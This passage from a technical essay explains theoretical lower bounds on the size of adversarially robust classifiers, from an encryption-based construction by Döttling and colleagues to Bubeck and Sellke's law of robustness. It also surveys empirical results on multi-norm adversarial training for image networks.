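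Döttling and colleagues therefore require something stronger. If a program can use a stored string to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than by guessing, then an efficient procedure must be able to recover the entire secret key from the program and the string. The key consists of ℓ random bits, which cannot be compressed, so the string has to be about as long as the key. A substantially shorter string, such as an excerpt or summary of the key, is of no noticeable use for decryption.

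They also need public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. This lets the adversary create false ciphertexts without any of the secret keys. The public keys and ciphertexts must stay short however long the secret keys are, because otherwise the inputs would be as large as the secret keys.

The construction starts with a random string z of ℓ bits, which makes up most of the secret key. The public key contains a short fingerprint of z, computed with a hash function for which no efficient algorithm can find two strings with the same fingerprint. The sender encrypts each bit so that only someone with a string matching the fingerprint can decrypt it. Many strings match, because the fingerprint is much shorter than z, but nobody can feasibly find a second one, so in practice decryption requires z itself.

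Finally, the scheme needs a way to make decryption depend on having such a string. Döttling, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Laconic Conditional Disclosure of Secrets and Applications*, had introduced a two-message protocol in which one party reveals a secret to another on the condition that a given statement is true, and a party with a proof of the statement can read the secret. In the classification task, the statement is that some string has the given fingerprint, and z is the proof. The messages stay short even if the proof is very long. The whole encryption scheme can rest on either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors.

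### One key or all of them

In the full task there are n features, each with its own public key pkᵢ and secret key skᵢ. An input with label b is

x = (Enc(pk₁, b), …, Enc(pkₙ, b)).

Every metric Döttling and colleagues allow protects n/2 + 1 features, so the adversary can rewrite the other n/2 − 1. For n = 10,000, it can rewrite 4,999 features. This gives the adversary much more freedom than most image experiments, which allow only small changes to pixels.

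The compact classifier stores one secret key and the number of the feature it belongs to, which takes about ℓ + log₂ n bits. If the learner knows the metric, it picks a protected feature, which the adversary cannot alter, so the classifier answers correctly on every input, with or without an attack. The learner only needs to know the number of one protected feature (14 bits for n = 10,000), not the whole set T.

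This classifier also handles random changes well. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features are chosen at random and replaced with encryptions of the wrong label. The classifier reads only one feature, which is among those replaced 1% of the time, so its error rate is 1%. An adversary allowed to alter that feature can make the classifier wrong every time by changing it alone.

The memorising classifier has a model of nℓ bits, which stores all n secret keys. It decrypts every feature and takes a majority vote. More than half of the copies are always genuine, so the vote is correct in every allowed metric, without using information about which one applies. Robustness to an unknown metric is therefore possible in this task, and the difficulty for compact classifiers comes from their size.

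The majority vote is also why the metrics must protect more than half of the features. If the adversary could rewrite exactly half, it could turn an input of either class into one with n/2 encryptions of 0 and n/2 encryptions of 1. Such an input could have come from either class, so a classifier that doesn't know the metric couldn't label it reliably, however large its model.

### The theorem and its sizes

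Döttling and colleagues prove that for every efficient classifier with a model of fewer than (n/2)ℓ bits, an efficient adversary can choose one of the metrics after training and fool the classifier in that metric. The adversary tests which features affect the classifier's answers, then chooses a metric that leaves those features unprotected. The theorem covers only efficient classifiers, because a classifier with unlimited running time could break the encryption and would not need the long keys.

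Here, to "fool" the classifier means to make it respond to altered inputs of one class almost exactly as it responds to genuine inputs of the other. The classifier therefore fails even if it has a third answer available for suspicious inputs, because its responses barely distinguish the altered inputs from genuine ones.

As an example, Döttling and colleagues take n = 10⁴ features, a security parameter λ of 10³ (which sets the length of the public keys and ciphertexts), and secret keys of ℓ = 10¹⁰ bits. The formulas then give these sizes:

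| | Formula | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | nλ | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
| Robust model, metric known | ℓ | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Lower bound, metric unknown | (n/2)ℓ | 5·10¹³ | 6.25 terabytes |
| Robust model, any allowed metric | nℓ | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |

The first row assumes each ciphertext has λ bits. The formal definition allows any length polynomial in λ, so real inputs could be much larger.

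The paper gives the lower bound as 2.5·10¹² bits, but with these values its formula, (n/2)ℓ, gives 5·10¹³, twenty times as much. Using the example's parameter k = n/4 in place of n/2 would not explain the printed number, since kℓ is 2.5·10¹³. By the theorem's formula, a model robust to the unknown metric must be at least 5,000 times as long as the one-key model. The printed figure would make that factor only 250.

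In this example, giving the learner the 14-bit number that identifies one protected feature reduces the model's size by at least 4.999·10¹³ bits. The reduction is this large because the learner receives the number before it has to choose what to store.

The lower bound is half the size of the full model, and the two-key case above helps explain the gap. A classifier with 5,000 of the 10,000 keys cannot be fooled in the theorem's sense. It always notices an attempt to pass off one class as the other, because the adversary can falsify at most 4,999 of the copies the classifier reads. It may still be unable to find the right label, since the adversary can falsify 2,500 of those copies and leave a tie. To be sure of a correct majority, a classifier that works from complete keys needs 9,999 of them, so that 5,000 genuine copies outnumber 4,999 false ones.

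### Learning the keys from examples

So far, the learner has received the secret keys directly. This makes its job easier, so a lower bound on model size under this assumption is a stronger result. But a learner normally receives only labelled examples. Ciphertexts reveal nothing useful about the secret keys, so if the inputs contained only ciphertexts, no efficient learner could find even the compact classifier.

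Döttling and colleagues solve this by adding a small piece of the keys, called a share, to every input. The method comes from secret sharing, which divides a secret so that only a sufficient number of shares reveals it. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers (3, 2), which defines the line f(z) = 3 + 2z. Each share is one point on this line, such as (1, 5) or (4, 11). Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so it takes two shares to determine the line and recover both numbers.

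For a longer secret, the line becomes a polynomial with more coefficients. The learning task cuts the list of all keys into t blocks of λ bits, s₁ to sₜ, and uses them as the coefficients of

f(z) = s₁ + s₂z + … + sₜzᵗ⁻¹,

with arithmetic in a finite number system of 2^λ elements, so that every value fits in λ bits. Each input includes a random z and the value f(z). A learner with t different points can solve for all the coefficients and read off the keys. It then builds either the compact or the memorising classifier as before, and the classifier ignores the shares in new inputs.

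In the worked example, a share adds 2,000 bits to an input of 10 million bits, an increase of 0.02%. The n secret keys have 10¹⁴ bits in total, which makes 10¹¹ blocks, so the learner needs about 100 billion examples. Recovering even one key takes that many examples, because every share mixes all the blocks. The theorem limits only the size of the model that the learner passes to the classifying algorithm, not the memory used in training.

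These figures complicate the claim that a robust classifier has to store everything. At 10⁷ bits each, 10¹¹ inputs take up 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes, while the full model takes up 10¹⁴ bits, which is 10,000 times smaller. But most of the training set is ciphertext, and anyone with the short public keys can produce more of it. The part worth keeping is the secret keys, and the full model contains all of them. Döttling and colleagues describe such a model as containing essentially the entire training data, which is accurate for the version in which the learner's data are the keys themselves. The model labels new inputs correctly under every allowed attack, so it generalises perfectly in the usual sense, although they say it fails to generalise beyond the training data. It does not compress the keys at all.

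## Why shorter models can be fooled, and how far the proof reaches

The proof that short models fail in the encryption task is mostly an attack that one could program. Döttling and colleagues give the adversary the short public keys and let it run the classifier on inputs of its choice, but never show it the model or any secret key. Under every allowed metric, the adversary can alter n/2 − 1 features, so it has to find fewer than n/2 features that together decide the classifier's answer.

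### Testing one feature at a time

With the public keys, the adversary can make any number of labelled inputs. It first measures the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Then it makes inputs in which feature 1 encrypts the wrong label and all the others encrypt the right one, and measures accuracy again. If the two accuracies differ by less than 3γ, where γ is a small tolerance, the adversary counts the classifier as insensitive to feature 1 and leaves that feature wrong in all later tests. Otherwise it counts the classifier as sensitive to feature 1 and makes that feature encrypt the right label again. It then tests features 2 through n in order in the same way.

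Each result is an average over random inputs, so it has some error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error with λ/γ² inputs is below γ, except with probability 2e^(−2λ). When the errors in two results are both below γ, a measured difference of at least 3γ means the true difference is at least γ, and a measured difference below 3γ means the true difference is below 5γ.

The adversary leaves insensitive features wrong because the classifier's output can depend on a combination of features even when changing one alone has no effect. Suppose the model contains the keys to features 1, 2 and 3, and the classifier takes a majority vote. Making feature 1 wrong changes nothing, since the other two outvote it. If the adversary then restored feature 1, making feature 2 or feature 3 wrong on its own would also change nothing, and the classifier would seem to use none of its keys. With feature 1 left wrong,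 making either of the others wrong changes the result. The adversary therefore lists features 2 and 3 as sensitive, and those two are enough to outvote feature 1.

After the last test, the sensitive features encrypt the right label and the others encrypt the wrong one. The classifier's accuracy on these inputs is within 5nγ of its original accuracy, because each feature left encrypting the wrong label changed the accuracy by less than 5γ.

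### From the tests to an attack

To make the classifier label an input of class 0 as class 1, the adversary replaces the sensitive features with encryptions of 1 and leaves the rest alone. All the other features encrypt 0, so the input now has exactly the form of the final test inputs for label 1. The classifier outputs 1 on those almost as often as on genuine inputs of class 1. The full proof treats each label separately, so this holds in both directions. The adversary then picks a metric that protects n/2 + 1 features, none of which are on its list.

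The attack listing in the paper's appendix has a mistake at this step. It rewrites the features the classifier is insensitive to, but also labels them as protected. The outline in the main text gives the correct set.

The attack is efficient only in the theoretical sense. For n = 10,000, keeping the total shift in accuracy below 5 percentage points requires a γ of 10⁻⁶. With λ = 1,000, each measurement takes 10¹⁵ inputs, and the whole attack takes more than 10¹⁹ runs of the classifier. A practical adversary could often do much better. If the classifier uses a single key, the adversary can find the right feature in 14 rounds by making half of the remaining features wrong in each round.

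### Why a short model has few sensitive features

The attack fails if the list of sensitive features is too long, because every allowed metric then protects some of them. The rest of the proof shows that a long list requires a long model.

Suppose the classifier is sensitive to feature i, and position i of a test input holds a ciphertext made with the i-th public key. The classifier's answers then differ measurably depending on whether the ciphertext contains 0 or 1, so the classifier and its model can tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart better than by guessing. The encryption scheme guarantees that an efficient procedure called an extractor can then recover the entire secret key from the classifier and its model.

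The proof of this guarantee uses the fingerprint of z, the random string that makes up most of the secret key. The protocol underlying the scheme ensures that the extractor finds a string z′ with the same fingerprint. If z′ were different from z, anyone who had generated the key could efficiently find two strings with the same fingerprint, which the hash function prevents. So z′ must be z. The adversary never runs the extractor, which is used only in the proof to show that the model contains the key.

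If a classifier is sensitive to k + 1 features, the extractor can therefore recover k + 1 keys, or (k + 1)ℓ random bits, from its model. A model of (k + 1)ℓ − λ bits is too short for this. There are 2^((k+1)ℓ−λ) such models, and each yields at most one set of keys, but there are 2^((k+1)ℓ) equally likely sets. The chance that a random set is recoverable is at most 2^(−λ), which is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for λ = 1,000. A model of this length is thus sensitive to at most k features. The same kind of counting gave the lower bound for a random lookup table.

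In the example with 10,000 features, the adversary can alter 4,999, so k is 4,999 and the attack works on every model of up to 5,000ℓ − λ bits. This is 1,000 bits below the theorem's bound of (n/2)ℓ. The extractor also reads the public keys, which contain the fingerprints, so a strict count should allow for them too. This lowers the bound by about 10⁷ bits out of 5·10¹³, which is negligible.

The bound cannot be raised for this kind of attack, because a classifier that checks 5,000 copies against each other already withstands it. But a less well-designed classifier can fail even with a much longer model. For example, a majority vote over 9,997 keys has only 4,999 sensitive features by the adversary's test, so the attack succeeds.

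### Cryptography against limited memory

In 1992, the cryptographer Ueli Maurer proposed the bounded-storage model, which bases secrecy on an eavesdropper's limited memory instead of limited computing power. In a typical scheme, a public source broadcasts a random string that is too long for anyone to store. Two people who share a short key use it to select a few positions, note the bits there, and encrypt a message with them. An eavesdropper who stored only part of the string is missing some of those bits and can't recover them later, even with the key and unlimited computing time.

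The learner in the encryption task is in a similar position to the eavesdropper. It sees all the secret keys but can pass on only a limited number of bits, and it must choose them before anyone knows which will matter. Döttling and colleagues took this idea from bounded-storage cryptography and expect it to give lower bounds on model size in other settings too.

Unlike Maurer's schemes, their theorem also depends on limits on computing power, through one of the two assumptions behind the encryption scheme. Decisional Diffie–Hellman is the assumption that, for a fixed element g of a suitable finite group, nobody who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. Learning with errors is the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small random error added, from equations with random right-hand sides. A large quantum computer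 would break Decisional Diffie–Hellman, so a version of the theorem for quantum classifiers would have to use learning with errors.

### A short model with unlimited time

A classifier with unlimited time needs only the n public keys in its model. Encryption combines the public key, the bit and some random numbers, so the classifier can encrypt 0 and 1 with every possible choice of random numbers and look for a result that matches each ciphertext. Decryption always returns the original bit, so no ciphertext can come from both 0 and 1. The classifier therefore recovers the bit in every genuine ciphertext, and a majority vote gives the right label in every allowed metric.

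In the worked example, this model has 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes. It is 5 million times smaller than the theorem's lower bound and a thousand times smaller than the one-key model, but it would take an astronomically long time to decrypt each ciphertext.

The lower bound for a random lookup table has no such exception, because its labels are incompressible. In the encryption task, only the secret keys are incompressible, and the short public keys determine the correct labels. The 2020 theorem is therefore about how many bits a classifier needs to answer in a reasonable time. This is arguably the more relevant question for real networks, since a classifier that takes far too long to answer has no practical use.

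### A metric chosen after training

The gap is this large only because the adversary can query the model. Without queries, the adversary would have to choose 4,999 of the 10,000 features blindly, and a model with one randomly chosen key would survive just over half the time. If the classifier also received the metric with the input, 20 keys would make it almost completely safe, because the chance that a blindly chosen metric protects none of them is about one in a million. Twenty keys take up 25 gigabytes, whereas the theorem's lower bound is 6.25 terabytes.

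Allowing queries is reasonable for a classifier that strangers can use, but letting the adversary choose the metric is harder to justify. For images, the adversary is usually limited to changes that people wouldn't notice, and that limit doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses. But designers describe the limit only approximately, so an adversary can look for changes that the description left out. In effect, the adversary then chooses among all the metrics compatible with human perception.

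The task itself is the least realistic part. Its features are interchangeable copies of the label, and reading each copy takes information that is of no use for reading the others. Photographs also contain redundant evidence, but the knowledge needed to use it probably overlaps a great deal. A network that can recognise a cat by its ears and by its outline may use many of the same weights for both. If so, being prepared for several metrics might require little extra size.

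### Networks attacked in another metric

In 2017, Madry and colleagues released an MNIST network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit and instead kept the sum of all pixel changes (the L1 norm, or "sum norm") small. Their altered images had an average total change of 34.3 and fooled the network 94.5% of the time. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that total would be about 0.04 per pixel, but the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.97. Their best max-norm attack fooled the network 99.9% of the time, but with a total change of 270.5.

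Training with a larger max-norm budget did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen raised the budget to 0.4, accuracy fell to 11% even on unaltered digits, about the same as a classifier that gives every image the same label.

The attack used three undefended networks with the same architecture to alter the images, so it did not need to query the defended network. This would not work in the encryption task, where two compact classifiers can hold different keys and have nothing in common. Real networks tend to share weaknesses, which makes them easier to attack than the theorem assumes.

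Training against larger changes in one metric can even make a network less robust to other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on six attacks not used in training, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. Scores are relative to those of networks trained against the attack being tested, which are set at roughly 100. As the max-norm training budget rose from 4 to 32 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the max-norm score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. An ordinary network scored 14.0 on those six, so max-norm training with the larger budget still helped, but less than with the smaller one.

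Newer networks have the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. On average, their robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst of several norms than in the max norm alone. Networks trained in the max norm were consistently least robust in the sum norm.

### Training for several metrics at once

A classifier is safe in every metric on a known list only if it withstands every change allowed under any of them. Experimenters measure this with union accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still labels correctly under attack in each of several metrics.

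For some tasks, no classifier of any size has good union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many weak ones. A small max-norm change can make the weak features of a +1 input look like those of a −1 input without changing the strong feature. A sum-norm change of 2 can flip the strong feature of a −1 input without changing the weak ones. Both altered inputs have a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features typical of −1. They have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than guess between them. The encryption task avoids this because, under each metric, a majority of the copies is protected.

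Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on whichever of several attacks worked best on each image. On CIFAR-10, they used a max-norm budget of 4/255 and a sum-norm budget of 2000/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy in its own metric | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Sum norm only | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Stronger of the two attacks | – | 61.1% |

Union accuracy would have been 66.2% with no loss compared with the two specialised networks, so covering both metrics lowered it by about 5 percentage points. The same method did much worse on MNIST, where the network was only about 50% accurate with the max norm, the sum norm and Euclidean distance together. This was partly because the network had learned to mask the gradients that the training attacks followed, so it looked robust in training but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

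Robustness to each metric on a list does not guarantee robustness to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both max-norm changes and rotations with shifts. Its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when they combined smaller versions of the two.

Tramèr and Boneh did not vary the size of their networks, but they did observe that the CIFAR-10 networks trained on several attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, far above their accuracy on new images. They suggest that these networks may be memorising more because they cannot find features that withstand both attacks. This would fit the idea that an uncertain metric leads a classifier to store its data, although here storing the data did not make the networks robust on new images.

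Later methods have improved union accuracy only gradually. On images where a network withstands one kind of attack, *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) penalizes differences between its predictions under that attack and under a second kind. Training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, this way from scratch gave a union accuracy of 44.6% on CIFAR-10 across the same three norms. Training on the strongest attack, as in 2019, gave 44.0%, and results varied by about 0.6 points between runs.

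A ResNet-18 trained for the max norm alone was 47.4% accurate in that norm. Training a network of the same size for the other two norms as well lowered this accuracy by about 3 points. The loss is small compared with the encryption task, where a model of the same size would fail completely. This suggests that the three usual norms, at the usual budgets, do not require very different information.

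Later work has continued to focus on training methods. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) addresses the heavy computation required to run every attack at every step as the number of attacks grows. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of budgets, using one size of network.

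*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and selects among them for each input, which is a little like storing several keys. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5%. These comparisons between methods do not separate the effect of size from that of training.

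### Larger networks under unfamiliar attacks

The losses are far greater when the list of attacks is long and training covers only part of it. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small shifts in pixel positions, each at 20 strengths. A score of 100 means that a network is as accurate under an attack as a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Every defence therefore had, under at least one attack, at most about a thirtieth of the specialised network's accuracy.

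Dai and colleagues also trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers (about 11 million to over 40 million parameters) in four ways: for the max norm, for Euclidean distance, for a perceptual metric, and for three norms together. The two smaller networks generally had higher scores than the two larger ones, but with perceptual training, larger networks tended to have better worst-case scores against colour changes and one type of pixel shift. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training.

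This result is consistent with the 2020 theorem, which shows that short models fail but not that ordinary training will make good use of a longer one. The memorising classifier in the encryption task is robust because its learner is designed to store every key, including those that most metrics would make unnecessary. Training a network against one attack does not similarly encourage it to store information that would help only against others, and its extra parameters may go into fitting that one attack.

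Jiang and Singh's results also let us compare sizes when training includes all three norms. They started from two networks that Sven Gowal and colleagues had trained for the max norm with extra data, one with about 36 million parameters and the other with about 267 million. After further training with Jiang and Singh's method, the smaller network had a union accuracy of 52.9% on CIFAR-10 and the larger one 53.3%. With an earlier method, they had 50.5% and 51.6%. A sevenfold increase in parameters therefore raised union accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

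## The law of robustness for networks that fit noisy data (2020–2021)

The lower bounds on size so far all come from tasks built to be hard. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) instead used random points with random labels, and conjectured that a small network that fits every label cannot be smooth. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general law that applies to almost any kind of network and to many data distributions. Both results concern the fit to a training set and the network's Lipschitz constant, so they don't directly bound adversarial loss on new inputs.

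### One neuron per training point

A two-layer network with k neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where ψ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The n training points lie at random on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and a coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1. According to the conjecture, with high probability every two-layer network that outputs the right label at all n points has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k).

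About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, because each neuron has d weights, which gives about n adjustable parameters for n equations. The conjecture implies that such a network has a Lipschitz constant of order √d or more. Keeping the constant from growing with d would require about n neurons, d times as many.

A two-layer network can fit the data smoothly with n neurons, one for each training point. The neuron for the point xᵢ computes 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9), which is 1 at xᵢ and falls to 0 at a distance of about 0.45. Random points in high dimension are nearly perpendicular and therefore about 1.4 apart, so each neuron is 0 at every other training point. The sum of the neurons, each multiplied by its point's label, fits the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. This network memorises the data, since its first-layer weights are the training points. If the conjecture holds, a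 much smaller two-layer network cannot be as smooth.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is about d. The output of a network with k neurons depends on the input only through k weighted sums, so only k directions in the input space matter. Two random points with opposite labels are about √2 apart, but only about √(2k/d) apart in those k directions. The output has to change by 2 over that distance, which takes a slope of about √(2d/k). The directions can depend on the data, but with d or more pairs of points, no choice of directions puts the pairs much farther apart on average. This gives a bound of order √(d/k), which is too weak to prove the conjecture when n is much larger than d.

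They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on 10,000 points with random labels, in dimensions from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 new random inputs. As d grew, this slope stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons. The true Lipschitz constants may be higher, because the slope may be steeper elsewhere. Training may also have missed smoother networks of the same size.

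*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for bounded weights three months before Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. The conjecture remained open for arbitrary weights until Shmalo's *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026) proved it, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and similar activation functions.

### Noise level and isoperimetry

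The general law needs labels that nobody can predict perfectly from the inputs. Its noise level is the variance that remains in the label y once the input x is known, averaged over inputs:

σ² = E[ Var(y | x) ]

σ² is the mean squared error of the best possible predictor, g(x) = E[y | x]. If the labels are +1 or −1 by coin toss, the best prediction is always 0 and σ² is 1. If the correct label depends on the input but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction is 0.8 or −0.8 and σ² is 0.36. A network with a training error well below 0.36 has fitted some of the flips, which it can do only by adapting to those particular examples.

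Isoperimetry is the condition that every smooth function of the input is almost constant over the data. A distribution in d dimensions satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

Pr[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

where E f is the average value of f. In other words, f rarely strays from its average by much more than L/√d. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere can be anything from −1 to 1, but for a random point in 784 dimensions it is typically within about 1/28 of zero. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or a cube, suitably scaled, satisfy the condition with a c that does not grow with d. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, and later proofs weaken the condition further.

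Suppose that a class of functions has p bounded parameters and that its outputs change smoothly with them. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability over the n training examples, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

Here ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level, not a perturbation budget. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/k), as in the conjecture. Fitting n numbers smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with the n that the usual rule of thumb gives for fitting them at all.

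### Why one smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof is simplest for coin-toss labels and an exact fit. Take a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone draws the data. Suppose its average value is zero or less. At every training point with the label +1, f must then exceed its average by at least 1. By isoperimetry with t = 1, the probability of this at a given point is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n points have the label +1, and the points are independent, so

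Pr[ f fits all the labels ] ≤ 2^(n/2) · exp(−nd/(4cL²)).

If the average is positive, the same argument applies to the points labelled −1. When d is much larger than L², the exponential outweighs the factor in front, and the probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent.

For a class of N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. It stays tiny unless log N is at least of order nd/L². (The labels might be very unbalanced, but the chance of that doesn't depend on f, so there is no need to multiply it by N.)

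This is the same kind of counting as for a random lookup table. Without any smoothness requirement, a fixed function fits n coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so specifying a function in the class takes only about n bits. Requiring smoothness makes a fit far less likely. For random points on the unit sphere, c is about 1. With d = 784 and L = 2, f reaches the right value at a given +1 point with probability below 10⁻⁴², compared with 1/2 for a coin toss. For 60,000 points, the class must then contain at least 2 to the power 4.2 million functions, so specifying one takes about 4.2 million bits, 70 times the number of labels.

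When the labels are partly predictable or the fit is only approximate, Bubeck and Sellke look at the noise in each label, zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ). Expanding the square gives

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − 2zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + zᵢ².

Over the training set, zᵢ² averages about σ², and the first term on the right cannot be negative. A training error of σ² − ε is therefore possible only if zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) averages at least about ε/2. The average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero, so f must correlate with the noise. But a smooth f differs from its mean by only about L/√d, and for a function chosen in advance, the noise is as likely to raise the average as lower it. The average of zᵢf(xᵢ) over n points is therefore typically at most about L/√(nd), apart from a small contribution from the mean of f. The probability that a fixed f correlates strongly enough with the noise is at most 2·exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)).

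The constant 10⁴ makes this version much weaker at realistic sizes. In the example above, with ε = 1, it guarantees only about 1,700 bits, compared with 4.2 million from the direct argument. The law describes how the required size grows with n and d, but it can't give the minimum size of a particular network.

### From parameters to bits

The argument uses the data only after the list of functions is fixed, and it depends on the list only through its length. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's description size, which must be at least on the order of nd/L² bits for a smooth fit. Unlike the theorem about encrypted labels, this bound needs no cryptographic assumption and applies even to classifiers with unlimited running time.

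To apply this to real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke use their finite grid of rounded parameter settings. Every network in the class has a neighbour on this grid whose outputs differ from its own by at most ε/8. They can assume that labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no error exceeds 2. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), replacing a network with its neighbour changes the squared error by at most 4·ε/8 = ε/2. If a network's squared error is ε below the noise level, its neighbour's is therefore at least ε/2 below it.

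Rounding the parameters can make a function much steeper even when it barely changes the outputs, because a tiny ripple can have a steep slope. The proof therefore picks its grid points only from parameter settings whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

Describing a network on the grid takes p bits, up to a logarithmic factor, and substituting this for log N gives the bound √(nd/p).

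In a deep network, the sensitivity of the outputs to the parameters can grow exponentially with the number of layers D. The grid must then be finer, and each parameter can take about D times as many bits to specify, which weakens the bound to √(nd/(Dp)). If the product of the layers' norms is only polynomially large, the dependence on depth nearly disappears. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that uses depth to gain the extra smoothness the weaker bound allows. A weight used in many places, as in convolutional networks, counts as one parameter.

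### The memorising function and the sizes in between

The sum of bumps around the training points, which stores n(d + 1) numbers, comes close to the bound. If the training points are at least 1 apart and each bump falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, the bumps don't overlap and the Lipschitz constant is 2. For 60,000 random points on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, the closest pair is about 1.2 apart, so the spacing condition holds. This is consistent with isoperimetry because the bumps occupy almost none of the space, so the function is 0 nearly everywhere.

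The stored numbers can be very coarse. The model can keep only the sign of each coordinate of xᵢ, as a vector sᵢ with entries ±1/√d. In the example, sᵢ·x is about 0.8 at xᵢ and below 0.25 at every other training point. To classify x, the model takes the largest of these products over the points labelled +1 and rescales it so that values up to 0.25 become 0 and values from 0.75 become 1. It then does the same for the points labelled −1 and subtracts the second result from the first. This fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4, using about 47 million bits, or 5.9 megabytes. For a constant of 4, the direct counting argument requires about a million bits, so this model is about 45 times as large as the argument requires.

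Smaller models can store fewer coordinates per point. Bubeck and Sellke project the data onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/n and place the bumps there. For random points on a sphere, this can mean keeping the first p/n coordinates. The function then stores about p numbers. Projection multiplies typical distances by √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower by the same factor, which makes their slopes steeper by √(nd/p). The resulting slope matches the lower bound, up to constants and logarithms.

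With n = 60,000 and d = 784, the dimensions of MNIST, the trade-off looks like this, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Coordinates stored per point | Parameters p | Size at 16 bits each | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (p = n) | 60,000 | 120 kilobytes | 28 |
| 49 | 2.94 million | 5.9 megabytes | 4 |
| 196 | 11.8 million | 23.5 megabytes | 2 |
| 784 (p = nd) | 47.04 million | 94 megabytes | 1 |

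If a network's score at a point is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 28, the point is at least 1/28, or about 0.036, from the decision boundary, compared with at least 1 for a constant of 1. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, since fitting opposite labels at points about 1.4 apart already requires a constant of about 1.4. A high constant can also come from a steep region far from the data, but von Berg and colleagues later proved a version of the law for the average distance to the decision boundary, in which a robust fit also takes on the order of nd parameters.

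The projection does not work all the way down to p = n, because 60,000 points on a single line are too crowded. The number of coordinates has to be at least of order log n. Far below n parameters, there is usually nothing to trade off. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves that beating the noise level by ε takes a class with a complexity of order nε², even if its functions may be arbitrarily steep. (Complexity here is the parameter count times a logarithm, plus a small term.)

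The table treats all 784 pixels as independent directions. The pixels of real digits are strongly related, so Bubeck and Sellke used a much lower dimension for their speculative predictions about MNIST and ImageNet.

### Distilled and pruned networks

The law also applies to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It covers every parameter setting of the small network, however training arrives at it. If the small network has s parameters and fits the same noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least of order √(nd/s), however smooth the teacher is.

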